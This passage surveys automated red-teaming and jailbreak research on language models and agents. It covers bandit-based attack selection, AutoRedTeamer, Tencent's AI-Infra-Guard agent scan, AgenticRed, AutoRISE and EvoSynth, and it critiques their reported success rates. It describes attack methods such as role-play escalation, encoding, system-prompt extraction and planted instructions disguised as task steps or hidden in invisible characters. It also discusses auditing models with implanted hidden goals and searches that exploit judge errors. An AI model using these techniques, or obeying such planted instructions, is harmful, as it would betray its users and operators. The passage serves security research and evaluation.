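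Exploring is more worthwhile when more testing remains. Suppose the tester gives the historical setting seven more tries, learns which attack is better and uses that one from then on. With 100 requests left, the tester would expect 60 successes from role-play alone. Exploring raises this to about 80 if the historical setting works 80% of the time, and lowers it to about 58 if it works 33% of the time. With only ten requests left, exploring could add only about two successes, which does not justify an 80% chance of a loss. A tester may still want to explore, because even an attack with a lower success rate can reveal a weakness that role-play does not.

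*RedTWIZ* (Horal, Pina and colleagues, 2025) compared such rules on a pool of seven attacks against coding assistants. Each run began with 200 attempts divided equally among the attacks, followed by 200 in which the rule determined which attack to use. The table gives success rates for the second 200. Epsilon-greedy usually uses the attack with the best record and otherwise uses a random one.

| Rule | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Amazon Nova Pro |
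|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 78% | 29% | 80% |
| Epsilon-greedy | 85% | 57% | 85% |
| UCB | 84% | 65.5% | 87.5% |
| Thompson sampling | 84% | 70.5% | 87% |

Choosing attacks based on past results more than doubled the success rate on Claude with Thompson sampling, but it helped much less on Llama, where most of the attacks already worked well. It also made the tests less varied. On Llama, epsilon-greedy used one attack in 147 of its 200 attempts, and Thompson sampling never used an attack that had succeeded in 25 of 28 attempts when all attacks were tried equally often. UCB used all seven attacks with almost no loss in success rate, so Horal and colleagues chose it to select attacks in a competition.

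A larger experiment raises doubts about fitting the attack to each request. Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, applied bandit rules to 70 known jailbreaks and 15 open models. When the rules were trained only on other subject areas, Thompson sampling averaged an 85% success rate, while three rules that also used an embedding of each request averaged between 47% and 70%. The researchers could not fully explain the gap but suspect the embeddings and how the rules used them, so a language model that reads the request might do better.

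Results depended heavily on the target model, however. On OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Thompson sampling reached 49%, while one of the jailbreaks that did best on other models reached only 6%. AutoRedTeamer could therefore choose attacks poorly if its memory came from tests of another model. The bandit rules also had about 9,000 practice requests, and most of the rules did much worse without practice. AutoRedTeamer's main test had only 240 requests.

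### Results on HarmBench

That test used 240 HarmBench requests and four targets. GPT-4o judged the replies.

| Method | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o | Mixtral 8x7B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRedTeamer | 82% | 69% | 96% | 28% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 67% | 76% | 96% | 2% |
| TAP | 60% | 66% | 88% | 5% |
| PAIR | 60% | 53% | 81% | 4% |
| Pliny's prompt | 63% | 37% | 91% | 14% |

AutoRedTeamer had the highest success rate on Llama and Claude, tied with AutoDAN-Turbo on Mixtral, and scored lower than it on GPT-4o. Its lead on Claude is the most impressive result, though the number of successes was modest. All four target models date from 2023 or 2024 and are now outdated.

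AutoRedTeamer made 9 to 16 model calls per request, compared with about 26 for PAIR and more than 600 for TAP. The advertised 46% reduction in cost matches the drop from PAIR's 26 calls to AutoRedTeamer's 14 on Llama. But the full test on Llama took AutoRedTeamer almost four and a half hours and PAIR just over an hour and a half.

Developing the library took another 82 calls, while AutoDAN-Turbo needed about 60,000 to build its strategies. This comparison overstates AutoRedTeamer's advantage, because the system imported methods that other researchers had already spent time and queries developing.

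Having a pool of attacks helped most against defended models. RPO, a defense that adds optimized protective text to the input, cut PAIR's success rate on Llama from 60% to 7%, but cut AutoRedTeamer's only from 82% to 39%. The researchers attribute this to AutoRedTeamer's use of attacks in combination, since developers had designed and tested such defenses against single attacks.

To measure the value of the memory, they removed it in an experiment on GPT-4o:

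| Version | Success rate | Model calls | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 69% | 16 | 19,000 |
| Without memory | 43% | 24 | 26,000 |
| Random choice of attacks | 12% | 20 | 23,000 |

The memory raised the success rate by 26 percentage points and cut token use by about a quarter. Having the language model choose attacks contributed slightly more, since even without the memory it beat random choice by 31 points.

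Random choice is a surprisingly weak baseline, however. ArtPrompt alone succeeded for 39% of requests on the same target. Attacks that work separately may interfere with each other when applied in a random order, for instance when one rewrites text that another has encoded. Always using the best single attack would have been a harder baseline to beat.

The researchers also took the ten best combinations from the memory and tested each on HarmBench with Llama 3.1 70B as the target. Pliny's prompt combined with ArtPrompt succeeded for 83% of requests, about the same as the full system's 82%. AutoRedTeamer had to find that pair first, and picking the best of ten slightly inflates the pair's score. But after that, choosing a separate attack for each request seems to have added nothing to the average success rate on this target. The experiments do not show whether the same pair would have done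 as well on Claude.

### Generated tests for 314 kinds of risk

For a broader test, the researchers used AIR, a classification of AI risks drawn from government regulations and company policies. Its most detailed level has 314 categories. AIR-Bench, a fixed benchmark, covers these categories with human-curated prompts. AutoRedTeamer received only the category names and wrote its own prompts. It left out encoding-based attacks so that the finished prompts would stay readable and other testers could reuse them.

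On Llama 3 8B, success rose from 21% with the AIR-Bench prompts to 90% with AutoRedTeamer's, so the fixed benchmark greatly underestimated what a persistent attacker could get from the model. But AutoRedTeamer kept revising its prompts against the target while the AIR-Bench prompts stayed the same, so the result doesn't show that AutoRedTeamer writes better benchmark prompts. A fair comparison would freeze both sets and test them on a model that wasn't used to develop either set.

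The claim that AutoRedTeamer matches the diversity of human-curated prompts also has limited support. The researchers plotted embeddings of successful prompts from three risk groups. AutoRedTeamer's prompts were spread about as widely as AIR-Bench's and much more widely than PAIR's. A plot of three groups is weak evidence about the rest of the 314 categories, and prompts on widely spread topics can still use the same method of attack.

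### Testing the claim of lifelong learning

AutoRedTeamer's developers call it a lifelong system because it can keep adding attacks and learning from their use. They credit several of the added attacks to published work. Past Tense rewrites a request as a question about the past, Few-Shot adds examples, and a set of rewriting styles comes from Rainbow Teaming, an earlier system. They say the model itself invented two others: Cultural References, which wraps the request in obscure allusions, and Reasoning Puzzles, which encodes it as a puzzle.

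On Llama 3.1 70B, Cultural References succeeded for 48% of requests, more than Few-Shot (42%), ArtPrompt (40%) or Past Tense (31%) but less than PAIR or Pliny's prompt. Reasoning Puzzles has no separate figure. The full system succeeded for 75% of requests with only the original four attacks and 78% with only the additions. With both, it succeeded for 82% according to the tables and 86% according to the text, so the additions contributed 7 or 11 percentage points. No experiment measured how much of that gain came from published methods and how much from attacks the model invented.

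The strong result with only the additions suggests that an agent can assemble a useful library from the literature on its own. But the agent assembled this library once, before the tests. The experiments did not test whether it could find new attacks as papers appear and do better because of them, as lifelong learning would require. The library is also limited to the methods the agent can code, whereas AutoRISE and AgenticRed search over whole attack programs.

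The evidence that the memory improves with use is also indirect. AutoRedTeamer chose some effective attacks that use few resources more often in the last tenth of the HarmBench requests than in the first, but the researchers did not report whether its success rate rose or its use of resources fell. *RedCodeAgent* (2025), which describes an agent that attacks coding assistants, also found that memory made its attacks more successful, but that the order of the test cases had little effect.

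Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking*, measured learning over time more directly. Their system, MemoAttack, attacked Qwen3.5 with 400 harmful goals in sequence. As its memory filled, the average number of attempts per goal, calculated over the latest 50 goals, fell from 19.74 to 10.92. MemoAttack also succeeded for 93% to 97% of goals on three recent open models, so attack memories can work against newer models than those in AutoRedTeamer's tests.

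MemoAttack chooses strategies by a form of Thompson sampling, with separate estimates of how often each one makes progress and how often it fully succeeds. It puts new strategies on probation and retires those that stop working, but occasionally tries a retired strategy again in case it has become useful. AutoRedTeamer has no such procedure for handling old evidence, which matters when the target keeps changing. In the competition that Horal and colleagues entered, their success rate fell from 35% in one tournament to 12% in the next, partly because the opposing teams had strengthened their models.

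### AJAR and the ability to undo a failed step

AutoRedTeamer applies each new attack on top of the failed ones, so a poor early choice can hamper every later attempt. *AJAR* (Dou and Yang, 2026) addresses a similar problem in conversations. A target that has just refused a request may be more likely to refuse the next one, and the refusal stays in the conversation. The system can delete the failed exchange and continue from an earlier point. PAIR avoids the problem by starting fresh conversations, but it cannot build on requests the target has already complied with.

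AJAR separates the attack algorithm from the control of the conversation. Each algorithm runs as a service that can plan an attack, write the next message or score a reply. An agent running on DeepSeek V3.2 calls these services and decides whether to send a message, abandon a line of attack or roll back the conversation. It can also give the target simulated tools, including dangerous ones that record an attempted action without carrying it out. The services cover three published attacks: Crescendo, which escalates gradually; ActorAttack, which approaches the goal through a series of roles; and X-Teaming, which plans a conversation and revises the plan.

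On 200 HarmBench requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, X-Teaming succeeded on 65% in its original program and 76% in AJAR. The AJAR version succeeded on 47 requests where the original failed, and failed on 25 where the original succeeded. A standard paired test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.01, which is good evidence of an improvement but weaker than the p < 0.001 that Dou and Yang report.

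The agent rolled the conversation back at least once in 36 of AJAR's 47 extra successes. This fits the idea that deleting refusals helps, but the agent rolls back when it meets resistance, so the count alone is not evidence that rollback caused the success. Running AJAR with rollback disabled would test this more directly.

AutoRedTeamer carries results from one request to the next and chooses among many attacks. AJAR gives the agent finer control within one conversation, but the experiments ran each of its three attacks separately and did not test whether the agent could choose well among them. A system could combine AutoRedTeamer's memory with AJAR's rollback.

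Such a system would need separate records for chatbots and agents. When Dou and Yang gave the target tools, X-Teaming's success rate fell from 76% to 55.5%, while ActorAttack's rose from 51% to 56%. They suggest that tool calls interrupt the gradual buildup that X-Teaming depends on but can make ActorAttack's scenarios more concrete. A record built from chat tests would put X-Teaming 25 percentage points ahead, even though the two attacks perform about equally once the target has tools.

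## Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, with one agent for each attack family

AI-Infra-Guard, an open-source security tool from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, divides the work before the test begins, whereas AutoRedTeamer picks its next attack from a record of past results. AI-Infra-Guard's module for testing agents has four attackers, called workers, each looking for one kind of harm: leaked data, misused tools, obedience to planted instructions, or access beyond a user's rights.

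This is one of several modules that look for different kinds of evidence, as Yang, Zheng and colleagues explain in *Securing the AI Agent* (2026). A version number can show that a server runs software with a known flaw, and reading code can reveal a backdoor in an add-on. But a tester has to talk to a deployed agent to find out whether it will reveal its confidential instructions when someone asks cleverly.

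### From a manifest to a bounded conversation

A scan begins with reconnaissance, in which an agent talks to the target to learn what it can do, such as open files, run code or look up customer records. The four workers then use this information to attack in parallel, with a cap on how many run at once to stay within the target's rate limits.

Each worker follows a manifest, a set of plain-language instructions for one attack family. The manifest specifies which capability the attack requires and how to confirm that the target has it. It also describes which probes to send, how to escalate after a refusal, and how to tell a vulnerable reply from a safe one. PIMiner's strategy files are similar, but PIMiner compiles them from its own successful attacks, while the manifests come with the tool.

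The manifests allow the workers only one tool, which sends the target a message and returns its reply. A worker cannot see the target's logs or tool calls. It reads each reply, decides what to try next, and stops after a fixed number of steps. If the platform keeps a session open, the worker can build up to a request within one conversation.

Every message to a hosted agent costs money, so three rules limit the probing. If the target lacks the capability an attack needs, the worker sends at most one light probe. If the target has it, the worker starts with direct requests and moves on to role-play, encoding and finally overt jailbreaks only when the target refuses. After confirming one instance of a problem, the worker stops looking for that type. For example, a worker trying to extract the system prompt first asks for it, then asks in the role of an auditor, then requests it in encoded form.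 If the reply decodes to the real prompt, the worker records the finding and moves on. The final report includes the number of exchanges, so testers can compare the cost of scans.

### Four tests for success

The table summarizes the four families. The last column gives Yang and colleagues' own rating of the evidence.

| Family | What the target must have | Kind of probe | Sign of success | Evidence |
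|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data leakage | Almost any agent qualifies | Requests for instructions, credentials or personal data | A real secret, personal data or the system prompt in the reply | Objective |
| Tool abuse | Tools for files, code or the network | Requests to run a command, read a forbidden file or fetch a test address | Command output, file contents or a token from the test address | Objective |
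| Indirect injection | Documents or web pages as input | A document with a planted instruction | A marker word in the reply, or other obedience to the instruction | Partly objective |
| Authorization bypass | User roles, or data from several customers | Requests for other people's records or for administrators' actions | Another user's data, or a privileged action | Subjective |

The test address gives the clearest proof. The testers control a web page that contains a token, and the worker tries to make the target fetch that page. If the token can't be guessed, its appearance in the reply shows that the target visited the page.

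The marker word in the injection test is weaker evidence because the text given to the target already contains it. A target could quote the marker in an honest summary or in a warning to the user about a suspicious instruction. The worker also pastes the "document" into its own chat message, so the target receives the planted text from the user rather than from a tool or a search. A developer who has trained an agent to distrust tool results would learn little from this test about whether the training worked.

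A leaked secret is firm evidence because someone can check it without interpreting the conversation, for example by trying a leaked password on the account. But the worker cannot do this check through dialogue alone, and a language model can invent a convincing key or system prompt, or predict the output of a simple command without running it. Yang and colleagues' "objective" rating is therefore most reliable when the operator compares the reply with the real secret, or when the testers have planted a secret of their own.

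An apparent authorization bypass is harder to confirm. Suppose a user asks a support agent for everyone's orders and it lists a dozen. This is a breach if the orders are real and the user has no right to see them, but harmless if the agent made them up, they are demonstration data, or the account belongs to a manager. The conversation may look the same in all these cases, so the judge needs the access policy and the customer database.

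Even a fairly accurate judge can produce mostly false alarms here. If 10 of 100 agents have the flaw, and the judge flags 8 of them along with 9 of the 90 without it, more than half of its 17 findings are wrong. Weak evidence for a flaw doesn't make the flaw less severe. An agent that really shows customers each other's orders may be a bigger problem than one that reveals its instructions.

### Merging findings that overlap

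When the workers finish, a review stage merges their findings. It assigns each finding to a category in a standard list of agent risks from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, and attaches the exchange that supports it. Yang and colleagues give no rule for deciding when two findings are duplicates.

Such a rule matters because the families overlap. If a planted instruction makes the target reveal its system prompt, the result is both an indirect injection and a data leak. Tencent Zhuque Lab's *Why AI Agent’s Memory Becomes Attacker’s Data Goldmine* (2026) shows how this overlap can confuse the count of vulnerabilities. In its demonstration, a malicious web page caused an agent to send an attacker an API key from its memory by hiding the key in the addresses of the pages it requested. The scan's summary lists one vulnerability, but the report correctly describes two issues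 from this single attack: the agent made requests on the attacker's behalf, and it leaked the key.

Merging by consequence would also be risky. A target might leak the same key through role-play and through a planted document, and a developer who fixed only the first would still have a leak. A better criterion is whether one repair would stop both attacks.

*Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes how the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare uses that criterion in a system that searches source code for vulnerabilities. The system also assigns one agent to each class of attack. By June 2026, its database held 13,841 findings, which form about 96 million possible pairs, far too many for a language model to compare. Ordinary code therefore shortlists possible matches for each finding, using details such as the affected files and functions. An agent then judges whether a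 single fix would close several of them. If a later run finds the same bug again, the system reopens the old record instead of creating a new one.

AI-Infra-Guard could not copy this directly, because a conversation with a hosted agent does not show which file or function is at fault. It could still group findings by the capability each attack used and the data it reached, then repeat the attacks after each repair.

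### No test of specialists against a generalist

Yang and colleagues report no success rate, false-alarm rate or average cost for the agent scan, and they do not compare the four specialists with a single generalist. The paper's only detection results are for a different module, which inspects packages of instructions and code that people install to give agents new abilities.

In the demonstration with the leaked API key, the scan found the flaw in about a minute and a half. However, Tencent Zhuque Lab had built the target to be vulnerable and had instructed it to follow directions on web pages. One success against such a target shows that the scanner can work, but not how many flaws it misses in an ordinary agent.

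Specialists could plausibly do better than a generalist because each worker has only one manifest to keep track of, and time spent on an easily found leak does not reduce the time for authorization tests. Cloudflare moved from a single long session to many narrow agents partly because the model forgot earlier bugs as its context filled up. But Cloudflare made that engineering decision for tasks much longer than a short chatbot conversation. A generalist may also be better at attacks that combine families, since the agent that plants an instruction could then exploit the tool access it gains.

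A fair test would give one generalist as many messages as the four specialist workers have together, because the specialists might otherwise win just by having four times as many attempts. It would also use both agents with known flaws and sound ones. Damianakis and Psounis measured the gains from combining attackers, but all of their attackers attempt prompt injection.

Because the list of families is fixed, there is also no agent for a kind of harm that nobody anticipated. Tencent has been extending the list. According to Cankurt's *AI-Infra-Guard* (2026), a July release expanded the agent scan to ten detection skills, five of which run by default.

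### Consequences and methods in one grid

AI-Infra-Guard's four families describe what goes wrong. Prompt engineering and token manipulation describe how the attacker changes the input. A single attack has both a consequence and a method, so the two classifications form a grid:

| Consequence | Prompt engineering | Token manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Data leakage | Pose as an auditor who needs the data | Request the data in encoded form |
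| Tool abuse | Present a forbidden action as debugging | Encode the forbidden action |
| Indirect injection | Disguise planted text as the last step of a task | Hide planted text in invisible characters |
| Authorization bypass | Claim to be an administrator | Misspell a restricted name to get past a filter |

Suppose an agent resists everything except encoded requests to misuse its tools. A tester who checks all four consequences in plain language finds nothing, and so does one who tries every encoding but only looks for leaks. Even tests that cover every row and every column can miss the flaw, because four tests can do that and leave the other four of the eight cells untested.

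The workers use both kinds of method, since the manifests escalate from direct requests to role-play and encoding. But because of the stop rule, a worker that gets the system prompt by posing as an auditor does not test whether encoding would have worked too. The rule is a sensible way to find one example of each problem efficiently, but a tester cannot calculate technique coverage from the results. AI-Infra-Guard's separate jailbreak module is better suited to measuring coverage. It has about 70 encodings, as well as conversational attacks and tree searches, and reports a success rate for each combination of harm and method. However, it mainly tests what a model will write, rather than what an agent will do with its tools.

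In August 2026, Tencent ran a much larger grid of tests with a newer module that was still unreleased. Tencent Zhuque Lab's *A.I.G Red Team's DeepSeek Harness test* (2026) targeted an agent running on the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, without added protections. The test combined 35 goals with 13 attack methods and 16 places to plant the attack text, such as web pages and spreadsheets. It delivered each attack both as plain text and in a real file, for a total of 14,560 runs (35 × 13 × 16 × 2). The test simulated the tools for sensitive actions, so no email or payment went out.

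The success rate varied widely with both the goal and the method. According to a model judge, the attacks fully succeeded in 5.3% of runs overall. The rate was 35.7% for the three goals that only required the agent to output a marker and 2.5% for the 32 that required a harmful tool call, so the three marker goals account for more than half of all the successes. An injection test that checks only for a marker, as AI-Infra-Guard's worker often does, could make an agent appear far more dangerous than it is.

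The most effective method disguised the planted instruction as the next step of a task that was already complete. In plain text, it succeeded 17.0% of the time, compared with 5.7% for the undisguised instruction and 3.4% for the instruction split into pieces.

Success also depended on how the attack was delivered. Text hidden in invisible characters never succeeded when the test delivered it as plain text, but it succeeded in 25.5% of runs when the agent had to extract it from a real file. Both figures come from a rule-based judge, which can be too generous. For attacks that obscured the wording, it counted 13.6% of plain-text runs as successes, while the model judge counted only 9.1%. Even so, a tester who only pasted text into the agent's input would have missed the weakness.

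Each combination ran only once. The averages for a method or a goal cover hundreds of runs, but one failed attempt is poor evidence that the agent resists that attack.

### Anthropic's three auditing agents

Anthropic divided a related job, alignment auditing, among three agents by type of work (Marks, trentbrick and colleagues, 2025). Alignment auditing is the search for undesirable tendencies in a model, such as flattery or a hidden goal. One agent conducts open-ended investigations, another builds tests for a behavior that a researcher specifies, and the third holds hundreds of exploratory conversations in parallel. Unlike Yang and colleagues' agent scan, all three have been tested on models in which the researchers had implanted problems, so they knew what the agents should find.

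The investigator had to discover the goal of a model trained to keep it secret. It could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which examine the model's internal activity. The training data and interpretability tools turned out to be essential, and an outsider would have neither. A single investigator found the goal 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses.

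Running many investigators in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Pooling helps because each new investigator can start from a different idea. If each run independently had a 13% chance of finding the goal, at least one of ten would find it about 75% of the time, but the pooled result counts as a success only if the combining step also picks the right answer over the wrong ones. AI-Infra-Guard has an easier task in this respect, because its workers' findings can all be true at once and the review stage does not have to choose a single explanation.

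The improvement may be smaller on other models because the researchers also used this hidden-goal test while developing the investigator. They took steps to avoid tailoring the investigator to the test but could not rule out that they had.

The second agent designs, codes and runs an evaluation, then analyzes the results. An evaluation counted as working if it could distinguish a model with the implanted behavior from one without it, and 88% of runs met that standard. According to Maxim AI's *When AI Snitches*, the failures were concentrated in three of the subtlest behaviors.

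The third agent, the broad red-teamer, found seven of ten implanted behaviors without being told what to look for. With only ten cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 89%. Maxim AI reports that the investigator also identified seven of ten, so the red-teamer's breadth gave it no apparent advantage in this test. Its drawback is that it produces many transcripts that might be worrying, and a person has to read them.

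Anthropic also used the red-teamer on Claude 4, where it found behaviors that nobody had implanted, including a tendency for conversations to drift into what the company called a "spiritual bliss" state. A worker whose manifest covered data leaks or tool abuse would not have been instructed to report it.

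## AutoRISE and AgenticRed, agents that rewrite the attack method

In most of the attackers described so far, including PAIR, AutoRedTeamer and AI-Infra-Guard, a model writes the prompts but people wrote the procedure. The model cannot change the order of the steps or how feedback reaches the attacker. In AgenticRed (January 2026) and AutoRISE (April 2026), a model writes the procedure as a program, measures how well the program attacks, and rewrites it. The agents in *Claudini* did the same for token optimizers.

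Suppose role-play works for requests about fraud but not for requests about weapons. A search over prompts can only look for a better prompt for each request. A search over programs can add a rule that uses a different technique for each kind of request, and the rule may also work for requests that weren't part of the search. But judging a change to a program takes many attacks, rather than the single attack needed to judge a new prompt.

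### One generation of AgenticRed

AgenticRed starts with an archive of two attack systems, each stored as code with its success rate. In Self-Refine, a model criticizes and rewrites its own output. The other system is an adaptation of an earlier method, Adversarial Reasoning, which repeatedly ranks and refines the instructions for an attacker model. The adapted version ranks them by how confident the judge is that an attack failed, so it can detect progress before any attack succeeds. One generation then has four steps:

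1. GPT-5, which *AgenticRed* calls the meta agent, reads the archive and writes three new attack systems as code.
2. Each candidate attacks 16 harmful requests. If its code crashes, the meta agent reads the error and repairs it.
3. The candidate with the highest success rate attacks 50 requests.
4. That candidate joins the archive with its new score, and the next generation begins.

Sixteen requests is a small sample. If one candidate would succeed on 70% of all requests and another on 60%, the weaker one would score higher on 16 random requests about one time in five. The larger test measures the winner more accurately, but it can't recover a better candidate that was already eliminated.

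The researchers ran ten generations against each of three small open models. They then tested the best system from each run on HarmBench requests that the search had not used:

| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgenticRed | 96% | 98% | 100% |
| Adversarial Reasoning | 60% | 88% | 80% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 36% | 62% | 83% |
| PAIR | – | 75% | 47% |
| Untargeted Jailbreak Attack | – | 72% | 63% |
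| Self-Refine | 4% | 14% | 58% |

The best system ran its own evolutionary search. It started with several known jailbreak techniques, kept the highest-scoring prompts, and combined and altered them.

In experiments on Llama 2, the search depended on its starting archive and its meta agent. It stopped improving after the second generation when the archive lacked the adapted Adversarial Reasoning, and it barely improved on the archive when DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5 as the meta agent. Writing one candidate per generation instead of three lowered the best score by only 6%, and the search still beat the baselines with a weaker attacker model. An early version had no functions for querying the target and the judge, and its systems never scored above 2%. That version also used GPT-3.5 as the meta agent, so the missing feedback may not be the only reason for the low scores.

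The program that evolved on Llama 2 also worked unchanged on commercial models. It succeeded on 100% of requests to GPT-5.1, 88% to GPT-5.2, 60% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 48% to Claude Haiku 4.5. X-Teaming, one of the attacks that AJAR runs, succeeded on 95.5%, 75.5%, 67.9% and 47.5% for the same models, so AgenticRed had a clear lead only on GPT-5.2. The X-Teaming figures come from another paper, which may have allowed a different number of attempts.

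"Without changes" refers to the program, which still searches for a new prompt for every request. It needed 94 queries per success on GPT-5.1 and 736 on Haiku 4.5. The program that evolved on Qwen3 needed 52 and 53 queries per success on the same two models, but it succeeded on fewer requests, 70% and 44%.

The meta agent also kept reusing the same designs. In the ten generations against Llama 2, all ten systems used attack templates and evolutionary operations, and eight tried to suppress typical refusal phrases. The researchers attribute this to the meta agent's training on published red-teaming work. When they rewarded candidates for successful prompts that differed from earlier ones, the prompts' embeddings spread further apart.

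### One cycle of AutoRISE

Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026), in *AutoRISE*, gave Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, a single file to edit. The file contains the prompt templates, the mix of techniques, the rules for choosing targets and the code that connects them. It started with nine known techniques, including role-play, hypothetical framing and encoding. A separate program, which the agent may not edit, runs the attacks for five minutes, collects verdicts from three judge models and calculates a score:

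S = 0.6 × success + 0.1 × (diversity + novelty + category coverage + target coverage).

Each quantity runs from 0 to 1. Diversity measures how far apart the prompts' embeddings are, and novelty is the share of prompts that do not closely resemble any from the last three cycles. Category coverage is the share of eight kinds of harm with at least three successes. Target coverage is the share of target models with at least one success.

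The agent also receives success rates for each technique and target, the judges' verdicts and sample replies. In an invented cycle, these might show that role-play almost never works for two of the eight kinds of harm. The agent guesses that those requests need another technique, adds a rule that provides one, and runs the attacks again:

| | Success | Diversity | Novelty | Categories | Targets | Score |
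|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 6 of 8 | 4 of 4 | 0.525 |
| After the edit | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 | 0.581 |

The score rose, so the agent keeps the edit. If the score had not risen, the agent would have restored the old file. Either way, it records its hypothesis and the result in a notebook that it reads in later cycles.

To test whether the freedom to rewrite code helped, the researchers ran three versions of the agent against GPT-4.1 for 30 cycles each. The first could change only numbers, such as how often to use each technique. The second could also add techniques as written templates, much like a strategy library. The third could edit anything in the file. Over the last 13 cycles, their success rates averaged 46%, 64% and 79%, respectively.

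Their best single cycles reached 55%, 83% and 85%. The version that could add templates nearly matched the unrestricted one at its peak but did not sustain that rate. Unlike the unrestricted agent, it could not add rules that matched techniques to kinds of harm. The experiment used only one target, so the advantage could be larger or smaller on a model that resists more attacks.

### AutoRISE's prompts on 11 models

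Gautam and colleagues ran AutoRISE twice to produce fixed sets of prompts. The Standard run attacked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 3 over 36 cycles. The Frontier run attacked GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, which have stronger safety training, over 150 cycles. The researchers kept 200 successful prompts from each run and sent them unchanged to 11 models from five families. They compared these prompts with seven established jailbreak datasets and with prompts from a version of AutoDAN-Turbo.

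Five of the 11 models were not attacked in either run. On these five, the Standard prompts beat the strongest baseline by an average of 17.0 percentage points. That baseline, JBDistill-Bench, is a selection of effective prompts from existing attacks.

| Held-out model | AutoRISE Standard | AutoRISE Frontier | JBDistill-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 88.0% | 43.5% | 37.0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 65.0% | 41.5% | 41.6% |
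| Kimi K2.5 | 23.0% | 40.5% | 24.6% |
| Grok 4 | 21.0% | 44.5% | 10.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.0% | 8.5% | 1.2% |
| Average | 40.0% | 35.7% | 23.0% |

Most of this lead comes from GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller version of a model that the Standard run had attacked. Without GPT-4.1-mini, the lead falls to 8.5 points. On Grok 4, another dataset, WildJailbreak, scored 28.6%, higher than the Standard prompts.

The advertised gain of up to 16 points on frontier models comes from o4-mini, where the Frontier prompts succeeded 26.8% of the time and the best baselines about 11%. On GPT-5.4, the figures were 12.2% and 1.4%. Both models were targets in the Frontier run that produced these prompts. GPT-5.2 was the only frontier target not used in that run, and the gain over the best baseline there was about 7 points.

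The two runs also relied on different attacks. Role-play, hypothetical framing and misleading examples produced 90% of the Standard run's successes. On the frontier targets, the nine starting techniques stalled at a success rate of 1% to 2%. The agent then added a cipher explained in the prompt and a technique that fills the target's context with harmless examples. Together, these two additions produced 97% of the Frontier run's successes.

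Gautam and colleagues suggest that the harder targets forced the agent to find more general weaknesses, which would explain why the Frontier prompts did about equally well on four of the five held-out models. This is plausible, but the Frontier run also lasted four times as long. The two techniques also resembled attacks that others had published in 2024, and the agent's instructions included a list of techniques and hints for attacking frontier models.

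When the researchers repeated the tests, individual prompts worked again only about 29% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 43% on o4-mini, although the averages over all 200 prompts hardly changed. A prompt selected after a single success may therefore have worked by chance.

The search was cheap. The Standard run cost $41 and produced 579 successful attacks, at about 7 cents each. The Frontier run cost $75 and produced 258, at about 29 cents each. The judges accounted for more than half the cost of each run.

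### EvoSynth and programs written during the attack

AutoRISE and AgenticRed finish developing their programs before the final test. A few months earlier, *Evolve the Method, Not the Prompts* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced EvoSynth, which continues to write code while it attacks. One agent proposes a kind of attack, another codes it, and a third runs the program and converses with the target. After a failure, a coordinator decides whether to change the idea or the code.

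EvoSynth succeeded on an average of 95.9% of HarmBench requests across seven models, compared with 85.7% for X-Teaming. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 85.5% and 52.5%. Replacing the code-writing agent with a simpler alternative lowered EvoSynth's average to 68.1%, a much larger drop than for any other agent.

These rates allow up to 180 queries per request, and the other methods had at least as many. They show what a persistent attacker can achieve, but provide little evidence of whether a finished program would work on a new request. Chen and colleagues report that EvoSynth used a fifth of its programs on more than 80% of requests. But that figure measures how often EvoSynth chose a program, which is weaker evidence of generality than success on requests not used to develop it.

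### Learning the judge's mistakes

All of these searches keep the programs that the judge scores highest, including programs that benefit from its errors. Suppose program A succeeds on 30 of 100 requests, and the judge wrongly counts 4 of its failures as successes. Program B succeeds on only 20, but its attacks draw long, evasive replies, and the judge wrongly counts 24 of its failures as successes. The scores are 34% for A and 44% for B, so the search keeps B and builds on it. This can happen even if the judge is accurate on ordinary replies, because the search favors any program that scores well, including one that draws the unusual replies the judge gets wrong.

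Rainbow Teaming evolves varied attack prompts. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), its first version scored them using a model's estimate of how likely each reply was to be unsafe. The search began to favor prompts whose safe replies the model misclassified as unsafe. A judge that compared replies with each other was harder to exploit.

Outside red-teaming, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an optimizer that padded every answer with empty phrases that used the judge's preferred vocabulary. The developers had also overfitted the judge, which agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the small set they used to tune it but only 51.9% on the full set.

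A search can learn the quirks of a benchmark in the same way, for example by writing code that suits the phrasing of HarmBench requests. The systems differ in how well their final tests guard against both problems:

| System | New in the final test | Attempts | Check on the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgenticRed | Requests, datasets and target models | Many per request | A second judge and people |
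| AutoRISE | Five target models | One per prompt, repeated in three runs | Human labels from older datasets |
| EvoSynth | Nothing, since it searches on each test request | Up to 180 queries | Three models and people |

AgenticRed reports the broadest checks. Its systems also reached 100% success on two other sets of requests, AdvBench and ClearHarm, so they probably did not overfit to HarmBench's wording. With StrongREJECT as the judge, its average score on Llama 2 was 0.58 out of 1, compared with 0.12 for AutoDAN-Turbo. AgenticRed's lead therefore did not depend on the original judge, but the 96% success rate overstates how useful the replies were to an attacker.

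Five people also reviewed 200 results. By majority vote, they rejected 13 of the 151 that the judge had counted as successes. The researchers conclude that the attacks were real and not a result of reward hacking, which is true of most of them. But the finished program uses the same judge during an attack and stops at the first result the judge counts as a success, so the judge's mistakes can inflate the program's success rate, as they can with PAIR.

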